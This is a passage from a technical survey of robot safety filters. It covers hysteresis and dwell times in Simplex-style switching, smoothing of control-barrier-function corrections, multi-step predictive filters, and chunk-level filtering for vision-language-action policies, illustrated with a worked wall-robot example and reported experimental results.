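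The argument holds only if the score can't jump. If the distance sensor is wrong by up to 1 cm in either direction, the measured distance can jump by 2 cm. A 10 cm band then protects only as well as an 8 cm band would with an exact sensor, and a band narrower than 2 cm guarantees nothing.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply the argument to AI agents that switch between two controllers while a machine runs. The agent selects the first controller when its score reaches δ and the second when it falls to −δ, and otherwise keeps the current one. The minimum time between switches is then 2δ/M. (If δ varies with the state, its smallest value counts.) Their proposition assumes that:

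- the score is a smooth function of the machine's state, the controller's parameters, the agent's memory, the outputs of its tools and its messages from people or other agents;
- all of these change continuously and stay within a bounded region.

The second assumption is doubtful for an agent. A tool's output or a message arrives all at once, so a score that depends on it can jump across the band. The band therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum time between switches.

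Eslami and Yu also give a condition under which the machine settles:

2δ/M > ln ν/(γ − r)

Here γ is the rate at which an energy-like function decays under either controller, ν is the largest factor by which a switch can raise that function, and r is the decay lost because the agent keeps adjusting its parameters. The condition concerns settling at a target. A filter also has to keep the machine on the right side of a boundary, and whether it does depends on where the hysteresis band lies.

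They tested the settling condition on a simulated linear system with two modes, not an AI agent, and they report no comparison of 2δ/M with the observed times between switches. Without delay or adaptation, the condition required 1.30 seconds between switches. The simulated system became stable at about 1.2 seconds according to their text, or 1.35 in a figure caption. This agreement may be a coincidence, because they took γ = 0.609 from the slower mode without its delayed term. With that term included and the delay set to zero, the mode decays at only 0.10 per second.

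### Why a fixed wait should apply in one direction only

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) uses a symmetric wait, in which the newly chosen controller must run for at least τ steps after any switch. The wait is needed because even a good controller may let the state grow at first, by a factor of up to κ, before shrinking it by a factor ρ at each step. For the shrinking to outweigh the growth, τ must exceed log κ/log(1/ρ), which is seven steps for κ = 2 and ρ = 0.9. The rule keeps the state bounded, but the bound need not lie inside a safe set.

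*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates a minimum wait for each mode and keeps the controller fixed until the next mode change, then updates it with new data.

A safety filter can't commit to the policy in this way. Suppose the wall robot's filter must wait one second after every switch and hands control to the policy 32.5 cm from the wall. The policy then drives the robot 67.5 cm past the wall before the backup is allowed to intervene.

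A filter should therefore engage at once and release late. Engaging late can cause a collision, while releasing late only reduces performance, provided the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. Stress tests in *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots with backup controllers, show the danger of starting the backup late. In 104 hours of simulated drone flight, the backup took control and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the filter had triggered the switch, but the operating system ran the backup program too late.

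Even a one-sided wait can be long. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, simulated about 1.2 million recoveries under a simple path-following backup. The slowest recovery from inside their certified region took 12.45 seconds, so they made the policy wait that long every time.

On a square track, their learned policy alone averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed up to 1.38 m from the path, exceeding the 1 m limit. With the filter, the robot stayed within 0.71 m but averaged 0.49 m/s, the same as the backup alone. At the backup's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 6.2 m during one wait, which is most of a 7.5 or 10 m straight section. They blame the lost speed on the wait and the small region where the policy was allowed to act. As one remedy, they suggest an average dwell time, which permits some quick switches as long as switches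 are rare overall.

### Rules for handing control back

Both designs by Jäger and colleagues belong to the Simplex family of switching filters, named after an architecture by Lui Sha and colleagues. According to Phan and colleagues, once the policy proposed an unsafe action in the original Simplex, it stayed off until a person turned it on again. This rule stops the switching, but it also takes the policy out of the task.

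Later designs return control to the policy automatically. Phan and colleagues use the distance rule above for their rover. For a simulated pendulum and an insulin pump, they simulate the policy for some time ahead and return control only if the backup would not have to intervene. With the simulation test, a policy that still commands forward at the wall would regain control only once the robot was far enough away, while one that now commands a turn away from the wall could take over immediately. They found that the exact distance or simulation time made little difference.

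Returning control late was a drawback in the rover tests too. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and in those it was in control for an average of 156 steps, or almost 16 seconds.

*SOTER* engages the backup if any action could take the system out of the safe set within two decision periods. It returns control once the system reaches a "safer" region, from which no action could do so. The paper presents this as a way to avoid oscillation, but the guarantee covers only one decision period, and every sampled filter already waits that long between decisions. In the drone experiment, the safer region began exactly where the engagement region ended, so there was no gap between them. The paper warns that too small a gap makes switching more likely, and leaves the size of the gap to the programmer. Its battery module has a wide gap, with the drone landing when its charge runs low and the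 policy regaining control only above 85%.

The drone took 10 seconds to complete a short course with the unsafe policy alone, 14 with the filter and 24 with the backup alone. In the long simulations, the policy had control more than 96% of the time. Interventions occurred only about once an hour, so these simulations hardly tested what happens when a policy keeps pressing against a constraint.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, control the voltage of a small power grid. Their filter returns control when

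h ≥ n·T·|dh/dt|

so that h would stay positive for n more steps at its current rate of change. The rate is the one under the backup, however, and the policy may behave quite differently. If the wall robot's backup is "stop", the rate is zero, and the rule returns control immediately at any distance from the wall. A second condition keeps the state n steps away from its operating limits, which prevents this only if the wall counts as one of those limits. Damare and colleagues call the rule heuristic. They mention a stricter version, based on the fastest possible change, that would guarantee n steps without another intervention but might leave the backup in control for too long.

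The table applies these rules to the wall robot, with ten updates a second, a backup that reverses at 0.5 m/s and n = 5. The values are calculated, assuming that the robot can stop instantly and that the wall is not an operating limit.

| Return rule | Policy regains control | Length of a cycle | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | When a person allows it | No cycle | None |
| *SOTER*, drone setting | 20 cm from the wall | 0.3 s | 10 cm |
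| Damare and colleagues | 25 cm from the wall | 0.6 s | 20 cm |
| Phan and colleagues, distance rule | 50 cm from the wall | 1.5 s | 50 cm |
| Fixed wait of 12.45 s | After 12.45 s | About 19 s | About 6 m |

The drone setting gives the same cycle as the filter without hysteresis.

In their October 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues replaced the fixed wait with a condition on the robot's state. An energy-like function V falls as the backup steers the robot back to the path. The policy regains control when V ≤ α·c, where c marks the edge of a small region around the path and α is at most 1. The backup engages only at the edge of a much larger region, so the gap between the two regions already acts as a hysteresis band.

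In simulation, changing α from 0.8 to 1.0 had no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed. The paper does not report how α affected the number of switches, so the test doesn't show whether this extra hysteresis prevents chattering. The paper lists that question as future work.

The new rule returned control much sooner. On an urban test track with a learned policy, no intervention lasted longer than 1.05 seconds, not counting some at the start and end of the route that the researchers excluded. The robot and the backups differed from those in the 2025 work, so the improvement is not due to the return rule alone. The researchers argue that V makes waiting times unnecessary, but V is known to decrease only while the backup is in control. A policy that keeps steering off the path would still send the robot back and forth between the two regions.

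The 2026 filter also chooses among several backups, and during a recovery it may switch only to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time. With two backups, it can switch at most once per recovery, so it can't chatter between them. But even a single switch can be unsafe. On the real robot, with a ten-step prediction, the robot exceeded the 1 m limit in 3 of 43 interventions when the filter used two backups, and never when it used either backup alone. The violations occurred when the filter switched directly to the faster backup.

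### Choosing a side around an obstacle

Hysteresis can end the switching when the filter has to choose between two ways around an obstacle. No continuous controller can succeed from every starting point in this case (see the section on stalls), but a controller that stores its choice can.

Suppose a round obstacle stands between a robot and its goal. The robot passes on the left if it is left of the straight line to the goal, and on the right otherwise. When the robot is on the line, a measurement error of 1 cm can reverse the choice. Errors that keep falling on the wrong side can hold the robot on the line until it reaches the obstacle.

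Suppose the controller stores the chosen side and changes it only when the measured position is more than 20 cm across the line. An error of 1 cm can't reverse the choice, and every step to the chosen side takes the robot further from the threshold. At the wall, however, each controller drives the robot towards the threshold where the other takes over. Storing the choice would also help with the circulation constraint of Han and colleagues, which always turns the robot in the same direction and can send it the long way round.

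Synergistic control barrier functions build this memory into a CBF filter. The designer supplies several functions, for example one for passing on the left and one for passing on the right. Each may have a stall point, but the designer chooses them so that wherever one stalls, another is better by at least a fixed gap. The filter switches when another function's advantage reaches this gap. The new function is then ahead by the full gap, so a small error can't trigger a switch back. To preserve safety, the state must also lie in the new function's safe set when the filter switches.

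Hysteresis-based reinforcement learning applies the same idea to learned policies. It finds the states where a trained policy's choice of side flips, divides the space into two overlapping regions, and trains a separate policy for each. The active policy keeps control until the state leaves its region, so the overlap acts as the hysteresis band. Measurement errors smaller than the overlap can't make the policies alternate.

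### Why a projection filter gains less

A projection filter has no backup to switch on or off, and its correction usually starts from zero. With α = 2 per second, the wall robot's filter starts acting 50 cm from the wall, where the allowed speed equals the policy's 1 m/s. Keeping the filter on until 60 cm would change nothing, because the rule allows more than 1 m/s between 50 and 60 cm.

Hysteresis would have an effect only if the filter used a stricter rule while it is on, such as a ≤ 2·(h − 0.1). The command, which has no jumps without hysteresis, would then jump from 1 to 0.8 m/s at 50 cm, and the robot would stop 10 cm short of the wall. The on-off filter of Ong and Ames is even stricter. It makes the robot retreat, which causes it to swing back and forth by 10 cm.

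Hysteresis is useful when a projection filter must choose between safe alternatives, such as passing a pillar on the left or right, but dangerous when several constraints must hold at once. In the corner of a room, a filter that corrects for only one wall at a time alternates between the two. Hysteresis that kept the filter on wall A would stop the alternation, but the policy would then drive the robot 10 cm further through wall B at every step.

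## Can the corrected action be smoothed without losing the safety guarantee?

Hysteresis makes the jumps in a safety filter's commands rarer but not smaller. A low-pass filter between the safety filter and the motors could soften the jumps by averaging each new action with earlier ones, but the motors would then receive averaged actions, which the safety guarantee doesn't cover.

### Why averaging afterwards fails

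Suppose the wall robot has a projection filter with γ = 1, so it may drive at full speed until the last 10 cm. A low-pass filter then sends the motors the average of the safety filter's output and the previous speed. The robot is 4 cm from the wall and has been driving at 1 m/s. Positive speeds are towards the wall.

| Step | h before | Safety filter's output | Applied speed | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
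| 1 | 4 cm | 0.40 m/s | 0.70 m/s | −3 cm |
| 2 | −3 cm | −0.30 m/s | 0.20 m/s | −5 cm |
| 3 | −5 cm | −0.50 m/s | −0.15 m/s | −3.5 cm |

Without the averaging, the robot would have stopped exactly at the wall after the first step. In the second step, the safety filter commands the robot to back up, but it still drives forward.

Smoothing the corrected action by averaging it with the previous one can break the safety guarantee. The average satisfies the rule if both actions satisfy it in the current state. But the previous action satisfied the rule in the previous state, when the robot was farther from the constraint, and may not satisfy it now.

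Averaging also adds lag, which lowers the largest safe barrier gain. If the low-pass filter gives the previous speed a weight of β, the robot approaches without crossing only if

α·T ≤ (1 − √β)/(1 + √β)

With T = 0.1 s and β = 0.5, α can be at most 1.7 per second. With β = 0.9, the limit is 0.26, so the robot has to start slowing almost 4 m from the wall. The rule α ≤ 1/(4L) from the section on boundary layers gives nearly the same values.

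Smoothing the policy's action before it reaches the safety filter keeps the guarantee, but it leaves any jumps that the filter produces. Smoothing the measurements instead also reduces chatter, but it can remove the action from the safety condition, a failure that *The Space-Time Transform* measured. If the measured distance h is smoothed with time constant τ, the smoothed distance hₛ changes at the rate (h − hₛ)/τ, whatever the current action is.

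### Putting the low-pass filter inside the guarantee

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, keep the low-pass filter but treat its output as part of the system's state. The motors receive the smoothed action u_f, and the safety filter chooses an auxiliary input ν that drives it:

du_f/dt = (ν − u_f)/τ

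For the wall robot, let u_f be the speed towards the wall. The ordinary rule is ψ ≥ 0, where ψ = α·h − u_f. Since u_f can no longer jump, the safety filter has to act before ψ reaches zero, so it applies a second rule of the same kind, dψ/dt ≥ −k·ψ. Written out, this is

du_f/dt ≤ k·(α·h − u_f) − α·u_f

With α = 2 and k = 10 per second, a robot driving at 1 m/s has to start slowing 60 cm from the wall instead of 50. In general, the extra distance is the speed divided by k. The ordinary filter's deceleration jumps from zero to 2 m/s² at 50 cm, while the new one rises gradually and peaks at 1.3 m/s². (These figures assume continuous updates.)

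Liu and colleagues apply similar rules to the upper and lower limits of the action. With gain κ in those rules, u_f can't change faster than κ times the width of its range, so it is Lipschitz continuous in time. This prevents abrupt commands and gives the robot's equations of motion a continuous input.

The guarantee requires ν to be Lipschitz continuous and a single ν to satisfy all the rules at once. The first condition may not hold, because ν comes from the same kind of optimization that could make the original action jump. The second fails if, for example, the wall robot's speed can range from −1 to 1 m/s and κ is 0.5 per second. At full speed the robot can then slow by at most 1 m/s², less than the 1.3 m/s² it needs, so partway through the approach no ν satisfies every rule.

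In their simulation, a 1,650 kg vehicle had to steer around a round obstacle of radius 1 m, starting 3 m from its centre at 2 m/s. The controller updated every 0.1 s. They compared their method with an ordinary high-order CBF and with a version that also penalized changes in the action. The penalized version reached the goal when the initial heading was 30 degrees to one side. At 15 degrees it ran out of allowed actions, while the other two methods succeeded. The new method gave the smoothest commands in the plots, and the penalty made little difference to smoothness, but they did not report a numerical measure of it.

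In the main tests, the low-pass filter's time constant was 2 ms, a fiftieth of the control step. The filter would have settled long before each update, so most of the smoothing probably came from the added rules. Increasing the time constant made the commands even smoother, and the vehicle came closer to the obstacle when k was larger.

### Smooth formulas for the correction

The projection filter's command has no jumps, but it has a kink where the correction starts. Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Smooth Safety Filters via the Implicit Function Theorem*, show how to remove the kink without weakening the rule. Let s be the slack that the nominal action would leave, and b = |g|². The projection filter's λ is the larger root of

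λ·(b·λ + s) = 0

The first factor is the size of the correction, and the second is the slack that remains after it. By the implicit function theorem, a root changes smoothly with s and b wherever the equation's derivative with respect to λ is nonzero. At s = 0 the two roots meet, so the derivative is zero, and λ has its kink there.

One of their formulas replaces the zero on the right with a small positive number, σ·b/4, which keeps the roots apart. The larger root is positive, so the second factor must be positive too, and the corrected action always satisfies the rule with some slack. With y = −s/b, the root is

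λ = ½·(y + √(y² + σ))

They call this "half-Sontag" because it makes half the correction of a formula by the mathematician Eduardo Sontag. A second option is the softplus function, λ = σ·ln(1 + e^(y/σ)). Both approach the projection filter as σ goes to zero. The table gives the wall robot's speed in m/s, with α = 2 per second.

| Distance to the wall | Projection | Softplus, σ = 0.1 | Half-Sontag, σ = 0.04 |
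|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 50 cm | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.900 |
| 25 cm | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.481 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.010 |

Smoothing adds a small correction where none is necessary, and this correction is largest near the old kink. Close to the wall, the command still changes about as steeply as before, so slow motors or slow updates cause the same overshoot. The formulas also assume that the rule holds with a margin wherever the action has no effect on h, so they don't cover the corridor robot at rest against its wall.

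Cohen and colleagues simulated a Segway that had to stop before a wall. A safety filter for a simplified model produced a safe speed, and a separate controller tracked it. With a very high tracking gain, the projection filter's kinked command led to instability and a collision, while the smooth command made the Segway oscillate but kept it safe. With a very low gain, the projection filter and the plain smooth formula both failed, and the Segway stayed safe only when the smooth correction was multiplied by a factor ε greater than 1, which added margin.

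With ε = 2, as in Sontag's original formula, and σ close to zero, that margin would make the wall robot stop 25 cm short of the wall.

### Merging several constraints into one

The smooth formulas handle one constraint. For several, a designer can first merge them into a single smooth h with a log-sum-exp formula:

h = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κ·h₁) + … + e^(−κ·h_N))

*Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* proves that this h lies at or below the smallest of the N functions, by at most ln(N)/κ. The merged safe set is therefore inside the real one. (In this formula, κ is a smoothing setting.)

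With κ = 10 per metre, the robot in the corner of a room has to stay at least ln(2)/10 = 6.9 cm from each wall if it is equally far from both. If the second wall is 30 cm away, the robot only has to stay 5 mm from the first. In a corridor less than 14 cm wide, no point would be in the safe set, even for a robot of no width.

The loss grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes for obstacles. It is 23 cm for ten obstacles at the same distance and 46 cm for a hundred.

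A larger κ reduces the loss but makes the gradient shift more abruptly from one wall to the other. With κ = 10, the first wall's share of the gradient falls from 90% to 10% while the difference between the two distances changes by 44 cm. With κ = 100, the same shift takes only 4.4 cm, so a robot that moves 10 cm per step can skip the transition and alternate between the walls again. In a simulation in *Composing Control Barrier Functions*, a robot steered smoothly around a rectangular obstacle with κ = 2, but its command jumped at the corner in the limit of infinite κ.

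The merged function also may not be a valid CBF. Midway between two opposite walls, for example, the gradients cancel and the action has no effect on h, so the filter cannot respond if both walls are closing in. *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Alan and De Schutter, 2025) proves that the merged function is valid for a range of κ if the original functions meet a strict safety condition, and derives an explicit minimum κ for bounded safe sets. The designer therefore needs a κ large enough for the proof to hold and small enough for the update rate. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) adds that merging can destroy convexity, which hampers planners that look for a convex safe region around the robot.

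### Rate limits and penalties

A more direct approach is to restrict how much the action may change from one step to the next. A soft penalty adds w·|a − a_prev|² to the filter's cost, where a_prev is the previous action. For a projection filter, completing the square shows that this is the same as replacing the nominal action with

(u + w·a_prev)/(1 + w)

and then projecting as usual. The penalty is thus a low-pass filter placed before the safety filter. It keeps the safety rule and cannot remove a jump that the rule itself requires, which may explain why it achieved so little for Liu and colleagues. Nor can a penalty take away an allowed action in a given state. Their penalized vehicle must have steered itself into a state where no action was left. (The next section covers drone tests that used a similar penalty as a baseline.)

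A hard rate limit bounds every change, but it can conflict with the safety rule. Suppose the wall robot's speed may change by at most 1 m/s², or 0.1 m/s per step, and α is 2 per second. At 50 cm from the wall, the robot may drive at 1 m/s. One step later, at 40 cm, the safety rule allows only 0.8 m/s, but the robot can slow only to 0.9 m/s, so no action satisfies both the rule and the rate limit. Even if the robot brakes as hard as the limit permits, it ends up 5 cm past the wall.

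The rate limit has to be at least α times the top speed to prevent this conflict at a flat wall. Here that means α ≤ 1 per second, so the robot starts slowing a metre from the wall.

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a filter with one safety constraint has any allowed action. The test sets each component of the action to the reachable value that raises h the most. If the rule fails even then, no allowed action exists. The test is useful because numerical solvers can fail on solvable problems. In 1,920 solvable random problems, one standard solver failed seven times, always near the edge of feasibility.

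They also simulated an aircraft whose angle of attack had to stay below 0.24 radians, with control surfaces limited to 2 radians per second. All 2,200 updates had a solution, and the angle stayed within the limit at every sample. Without the filter, the angle reached 0.412 radians. Autenrieb and colleagues warn that passing the test now doesn't ensure passing it later. In a related simulation, *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) found that barrier gains of 3 and 5 pushed the actuator to its rate limit, at the edge of feasibility, while gains of 2 and 1 did not.

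When no action satisfies both the actuator limits and the safety rule, the filter must relax one of them. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) keeps the actuator limits hard and lets the filter relax the safety rule, with a penalty for doing so. An allowed action then always exists, but safety is only approximate.

They train h to account for the actuators, to reduce the need for relaxation. A state counts as safe only if at least one of 22 simulated emergency manoeuvres would avoid a collision. This reclassified as unsafe 0.34% of the collision-free states at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37% of those at speeds above 4 m/s.

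In 200 simulated races at 4 m/s, their filter reduced unsafe runs from 12 to 0. Stalled runs rose from 20 to 31, and successful runs barely changed, from 168 to 169. On a simpler benchmark, Vamsi and colleagues compared the filter with SABLAS, an earlier method that penalizes violations during training. SABLAS stayed within the actuator limits throughout the episode in 53.38% of episodes, compared with 100% for the filter, but it reached the goal in 89%, compared with 71% for the filter.

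| Method | Safety rule | Size of changes | Does an action always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter afterwards | Not guaranteed | Reduced | Whenever the plain filter has one |
| Penalty on changes | Kept | Not bounded | Whenever the plain filter has one |
| Hard rate limit, hard safety rule | Kept while an action exists | Bounded | No |
| Hard rate limit, soft safety rule | Approximate | Bounded | Yes |
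| Filtered CBF | Kept while an action exists | Bounded | No |

### What smoothing does to the task

A smooth and safe command can still fail at the task. The best evidence comes from experiments on reducing the policy's own jerkiness, without a safety filter. Many vision-language-action models predict a batch of actions, execute the first few and then predict a new batch. Two successive batches may follow different plans, such as reaching for a cup from the left and then from the right, and the arm jerks when it switches from one to the other.

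Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested remedies for this in *SEAM*, using the π0.5 model on ten long simulated tasks. They measured jerk at the joins between batches.

| Method | Jerk | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.195 | 94.8% |
| Averaging overlapping batches | 0.031 | 82.7% |
| SEAM, which nudges each new batch towards the old one | 0.141 | 95.7% |
| SEAM with twice the strength | 0.147 | 89.5% |
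| Real-time chunking (RTC), which generates a new batch to continue the old one | 0.090 | 95.1% |

Averaging a reach from the left with one from the right can produce a motion that suits neither. Zhan and colleagues also saw averaging blur the timing of contact and delay grasps. On one task, success fell from 91.5% to 58.5%.

*ChunkFlow* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in performance on a benchmark that counts how many of five consecutive tasks a robot completes. Executing heavily overlapping batches without retraining lowered the average score from 4.29 to 3.60 and made the motion rougher. A light running average lowered the score only to 4.27.

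RTC left success unchanged in tests by Zhan and colleagues, but when Yang and colleagues tested it with π0.5 on long tasks from the same LIBERO benchmark family, success fell from 92.6% to 83.7%. Differences in how the two groups set up the model or RTC might explain the gap. Neither group measured constraint violations, so we can't assume that smoothing a safety filter's corrections would cause losses of the same size.

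## Does looking several steps ahead reduce the oscillation?

A predictive filter already looks ahead, because it searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a known safe region. But the standard version minimizes only the first correction and does not penalize later ones. It therefore lets the policy's actions through unchanged until the last moment when a safe sequence still exists, and then makes a large correction, even if its model is exact.

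Suppose the action sets the wall robot's acceleration, up to 4 m/s² in either direction, and the policy holds the speed at 1 m/s. At full braking, the robot stops in 12.5 cm. The standard filter does nothing until the robot is about that far from the wall, then brakes with the full 4 m/s². If the filter had started braking 50 cm from the wall, 1 m/s² would have been enough.

The same objective can make the command alternate. Suppose the robot is at rest 4 cm from the wall and the policy commands 4 m/s² towards it. The filter allows this for one step of 0.1 s, because full braking in the next step still stops the robot exactly at the wall. The command therefore jumps from full acceleration to full braking. If small disturbances keep pushing the robot back from the wall, the sequence repeats.

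### Counting future corrections

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the objective and kept the safety constraints. Their multi-step filter chooses the sequence of actions u₀, u₁, … that minimizes

Σ w(j)·|π(xⱼ) − uⱼ|² for j = 0, …, M − 1

where π(xⱼ) is the policy's action in the predicted state xⱼ, and w(j) is the weight of the correction j steps ahead. The filtering horizon M is the number of corrections that count. With M = 1, this is the standard filter.

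The filter estimates the policy's future actions by running the policy on its model for M steps without corrections. It then solves for the safe sequence closest to those actions, applies the first action in that sequence, and repeats at the next update.

The original wall robot obeys speed commands at once. The policy commands 1 m/s at every step, but the robot may cover at most h metres over the M steps. With equal weights, the optimal plan spreads the correction evenly over those steps, so the robot drives at h/(M·T) or 1 m/s, whichever is slower. This is the ordinary barrier rule with γ = 1/M.

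| Filtering horizon M | Equivalent γ | Filter starts correcting at | Largest understatement of the action's effect without crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 cm | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20 cm | Factor of 2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 50 cm | Factor of 5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 m | Factor of 10 |

With M = 5, the filter gives the same commands as the CBF filter with α = 2 per second. A longer filtering horizon therefore has the same benefits as a small γ, and the same drawback of intervening earlier and more often. Unlike the CBF filter, it doesn't require the engineer to find a barrier function, which is difficult for machines with inertia.

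Look-ahead can also make a barrier function easier to use. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) applies the barrier rule to a state several steps ahead instead of the next one. If an action takes three steps to affect the constraint, a rule on the next state can't limit that action, but a rule on a later state can. The relative degree then falls to one, and a single inequality is enough.

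### Cart-pole simulations

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues first tested the multi-step filter on a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The cart had to follow a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 m and a period of 5 seconds, while keeping the pole within 9.2 degrees of upright and the force within 10 N. They used three policies, one a classical linear controller and two trained by reinforcement learning.

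For each policy, they selected ten starting states in which the policy alone broke the constraints at least five times but the one-step filter could prevent this. The filters updated 15 times a second and planned 20 steps ahead, and each weight was 15% smaller than the one before.

The one-step filter chattered even though the model was very accurate, with one-step prediction errors of at most 0.0014. The multi-step filters reduced the norm of the input's rate of change by up to 73%, the largest correction by up to 52% and the overall magnitude of corrections by up to 25%. These are the best results across policies and horizons, so the typical gain was smaller.

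A one-step filter with a penalty on changes in the action made the commands about as smooth as the multi-step filters did, but the multi-step filters needed up to 66% fewer corrections. The penalty also altered commands far from any constraint. When the cart followed a safe but rapidly changing path, the penalized filter pulled it well off course, while the multi-step filter left the policy's commands unchanged.

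Compared with the one-step filter, solving the optimization problem took about 7% longer with M = 2, 22% longer with M = 5 and 60% longer with M = 10. The penalty added 45%.

### Drone flights

They then flew a Crazyflie 2.0 drone back and forth along a line. The reference path extended 1.5 m to each side, but the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 m of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. A linear controller served as the policy, and the drone flew five times with each filter from the same starting point. The table gives the averages.

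| Measure | No filter | One step | One step with penalty | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the input's rate of change (m/s) | 2.59 | 30.26 | 15.86 | 23.21 | 13.69 | 6.18 |
| Largest correction (m) | – | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Magnitude of corrections (m) | – | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Corrected steps, out of 497 | – | 76 | 299 | 81 | 175 | 194 |

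With M = 10, the rate norm was 80% lower than with the one-step filter, and the drone's peak-to-peak oscillation near the boundary fell from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. Looking only two steps ahead helped little. As the wall example predicts, the filter with M = 10 intervened earlier, correcting 39% of the steps compared with 15% for the one-step filter.

This is the best hardware evidence for any remedy discussed so far, because it compares several settings on the same task and measures both the commands and the motion. But it covers only one drone and one linear controller, and the learned policies were tested only in simulation.

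### What the guarantee covers

The safety proof shows recursive feasibility, which means that if the filter can find a safe plan now, it can find one at every later step. Removing the action already carried out from the previous plan and adding one backup action at the end, to keep the system in the known safe region, gives a safe plan for the next step. This works for any objective, so the multi-step filter is exactly as safe as the one-step filter. The paper does not prove that a larger M reduces chattering.

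The proof also needs a known bound on the model's error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used the largest error they observed while collecting data for the model, which was 0.0449 for the drone. A larger error in a later flight would invalidate the guarantee. Chattering makes such errors more likely, so a smoother filter makes the bound more likely to hold.

The filter must be able to run the policy in simulation at every update, which is possible when the policy is a neural network but not when it is a human operator. The researchers also tried replacing the policy with a simple approximation, such as a local linear fit, and found similar results. An engineer could try this for a human pilot, but the approximation would have to predict what the pilot will do next.

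### A loader on a construction site

Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent comparison in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*. They automated a 23.2-ton loader that bends in the middle and has few sensors. A learned controller tracks speed commands 100 times a second, and a predictive filter corrects those commands four times a second.

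Roullier and colleagues note that one-step filters can produce oscillating commands and that multi-step filters reduce this oscillation. They object that both kinds compare only actions, so the machine can drift from its intended route after a correction.

Their own filter also simulates the policy, but it penalizes the distance of both halves of the loader from the simulated path. In simulation, it avoided every obstacle and stayed closer to the planned route than existing filters did. It also worked in real time on the real machine under production conditions. They compared it with other filters only in simulation, and staying close to the route doesn't show how much the commands oscillated.

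### Longer horizons and stalls

A horizon long enough to stop oscillation may be too short to prevent a stall. Suppose the original wall robot is standing at the wall, with a gap two metres to its left, and the policy keeps commanding 1 m/s straight ahead. Standing still requires a correction of 1 m/s. Driving left at 1 m/s doubles the squared correction from 1 to 2, because the filter has to cancel the forward command and add a sideways one. But after two seconds the robot reaches the gap and no longer needs correction.

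Over the whole horizon, the detour adds 4 to the total that the filter minimizes, and standing still adds 1 per second. With equal weights, the detour has the lower total only if the filtering horizon exceeds four seconds, or 40 steps. No other sideways speed reduces the detour's total. With weights that shrink by 15% per step, as in the drone flights, the detour never has the lower total, however long the horizon is.

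Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, found that a longer horizon enabled a simulated car to park in one setting but not in another. Their policy proposes four manoeuvres, one for each parking space, with different probabilities, and a conventional predictive filter follows the most likely one. In an open car park, the car stalled with a horizon of one second but parked in all 50 runs with two seconds. When a wall blocked the side that the policy preferred, the car failed in all 50 runs even with the longer horizon.

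In the second case, the filter was tied to a manoeuvre that could not succeed. Jun and Joa instead search for a safe path that is likely under the four manoeuvres taken together, so their filter can switch to another manoeuvre. Their filter succeeded in 98 of 100 runs with the shorter horizon and 99 with the longer one. The failure with the longer horizon was a stall near an obstacle.

### Learned value functions

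Some filters learn a value function instead of planning at run time. This function gives the smallest safety margin that the system will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on, so a single number summarizes a very long look-ahead. These filters usually switch to a learned backup policy when the value gets too low, so the command can still jump.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tries to make smooth corrections possible by using the value as a barrier function. The system learns its states and dynamics from observations such as camera images. The paper finds two faults in earlier training methods:

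- They learn the safety margin as a classifier that labels states safe or unsafe, so the value function jumps between the two. The paper proves that the value function's Lipschitz constant, which limits its steepness, grows in proportion to that of the margin.
- They train the value function only on actions from the backup policy. Its estimates are then inaccurate for the nominal policy's actions, which are the ones the filter has to check.

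The first fault resembles the problem with the binary constraint signal in the driving tests (see the section on overshoot). The new filter, which corrects both faults, doubled the rate of completed tasks compared with earlier switching filters in experiments that included a real robot arm. Task completion is only indirect evidence of less oscillation, because a switching filter can also fail by taking control for too long.

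### Filtering a whole chunk of actions

Vision-language-action models make multi-step filtering easier in one respect. They already output their actions in batches, or chunks, so the filter doesn't have to simulate the policy to find out what it will command. *LIBERO-Safety* corrects the whole chunk at once by minimizing

Σ |uₖ − ûₖ|² + λ·Σ |uₖ − uₖ₋₁|² + ρ·Σ ξₖ

subject to hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ)·hₖ − ξₖ and ξₖ ≥ 0

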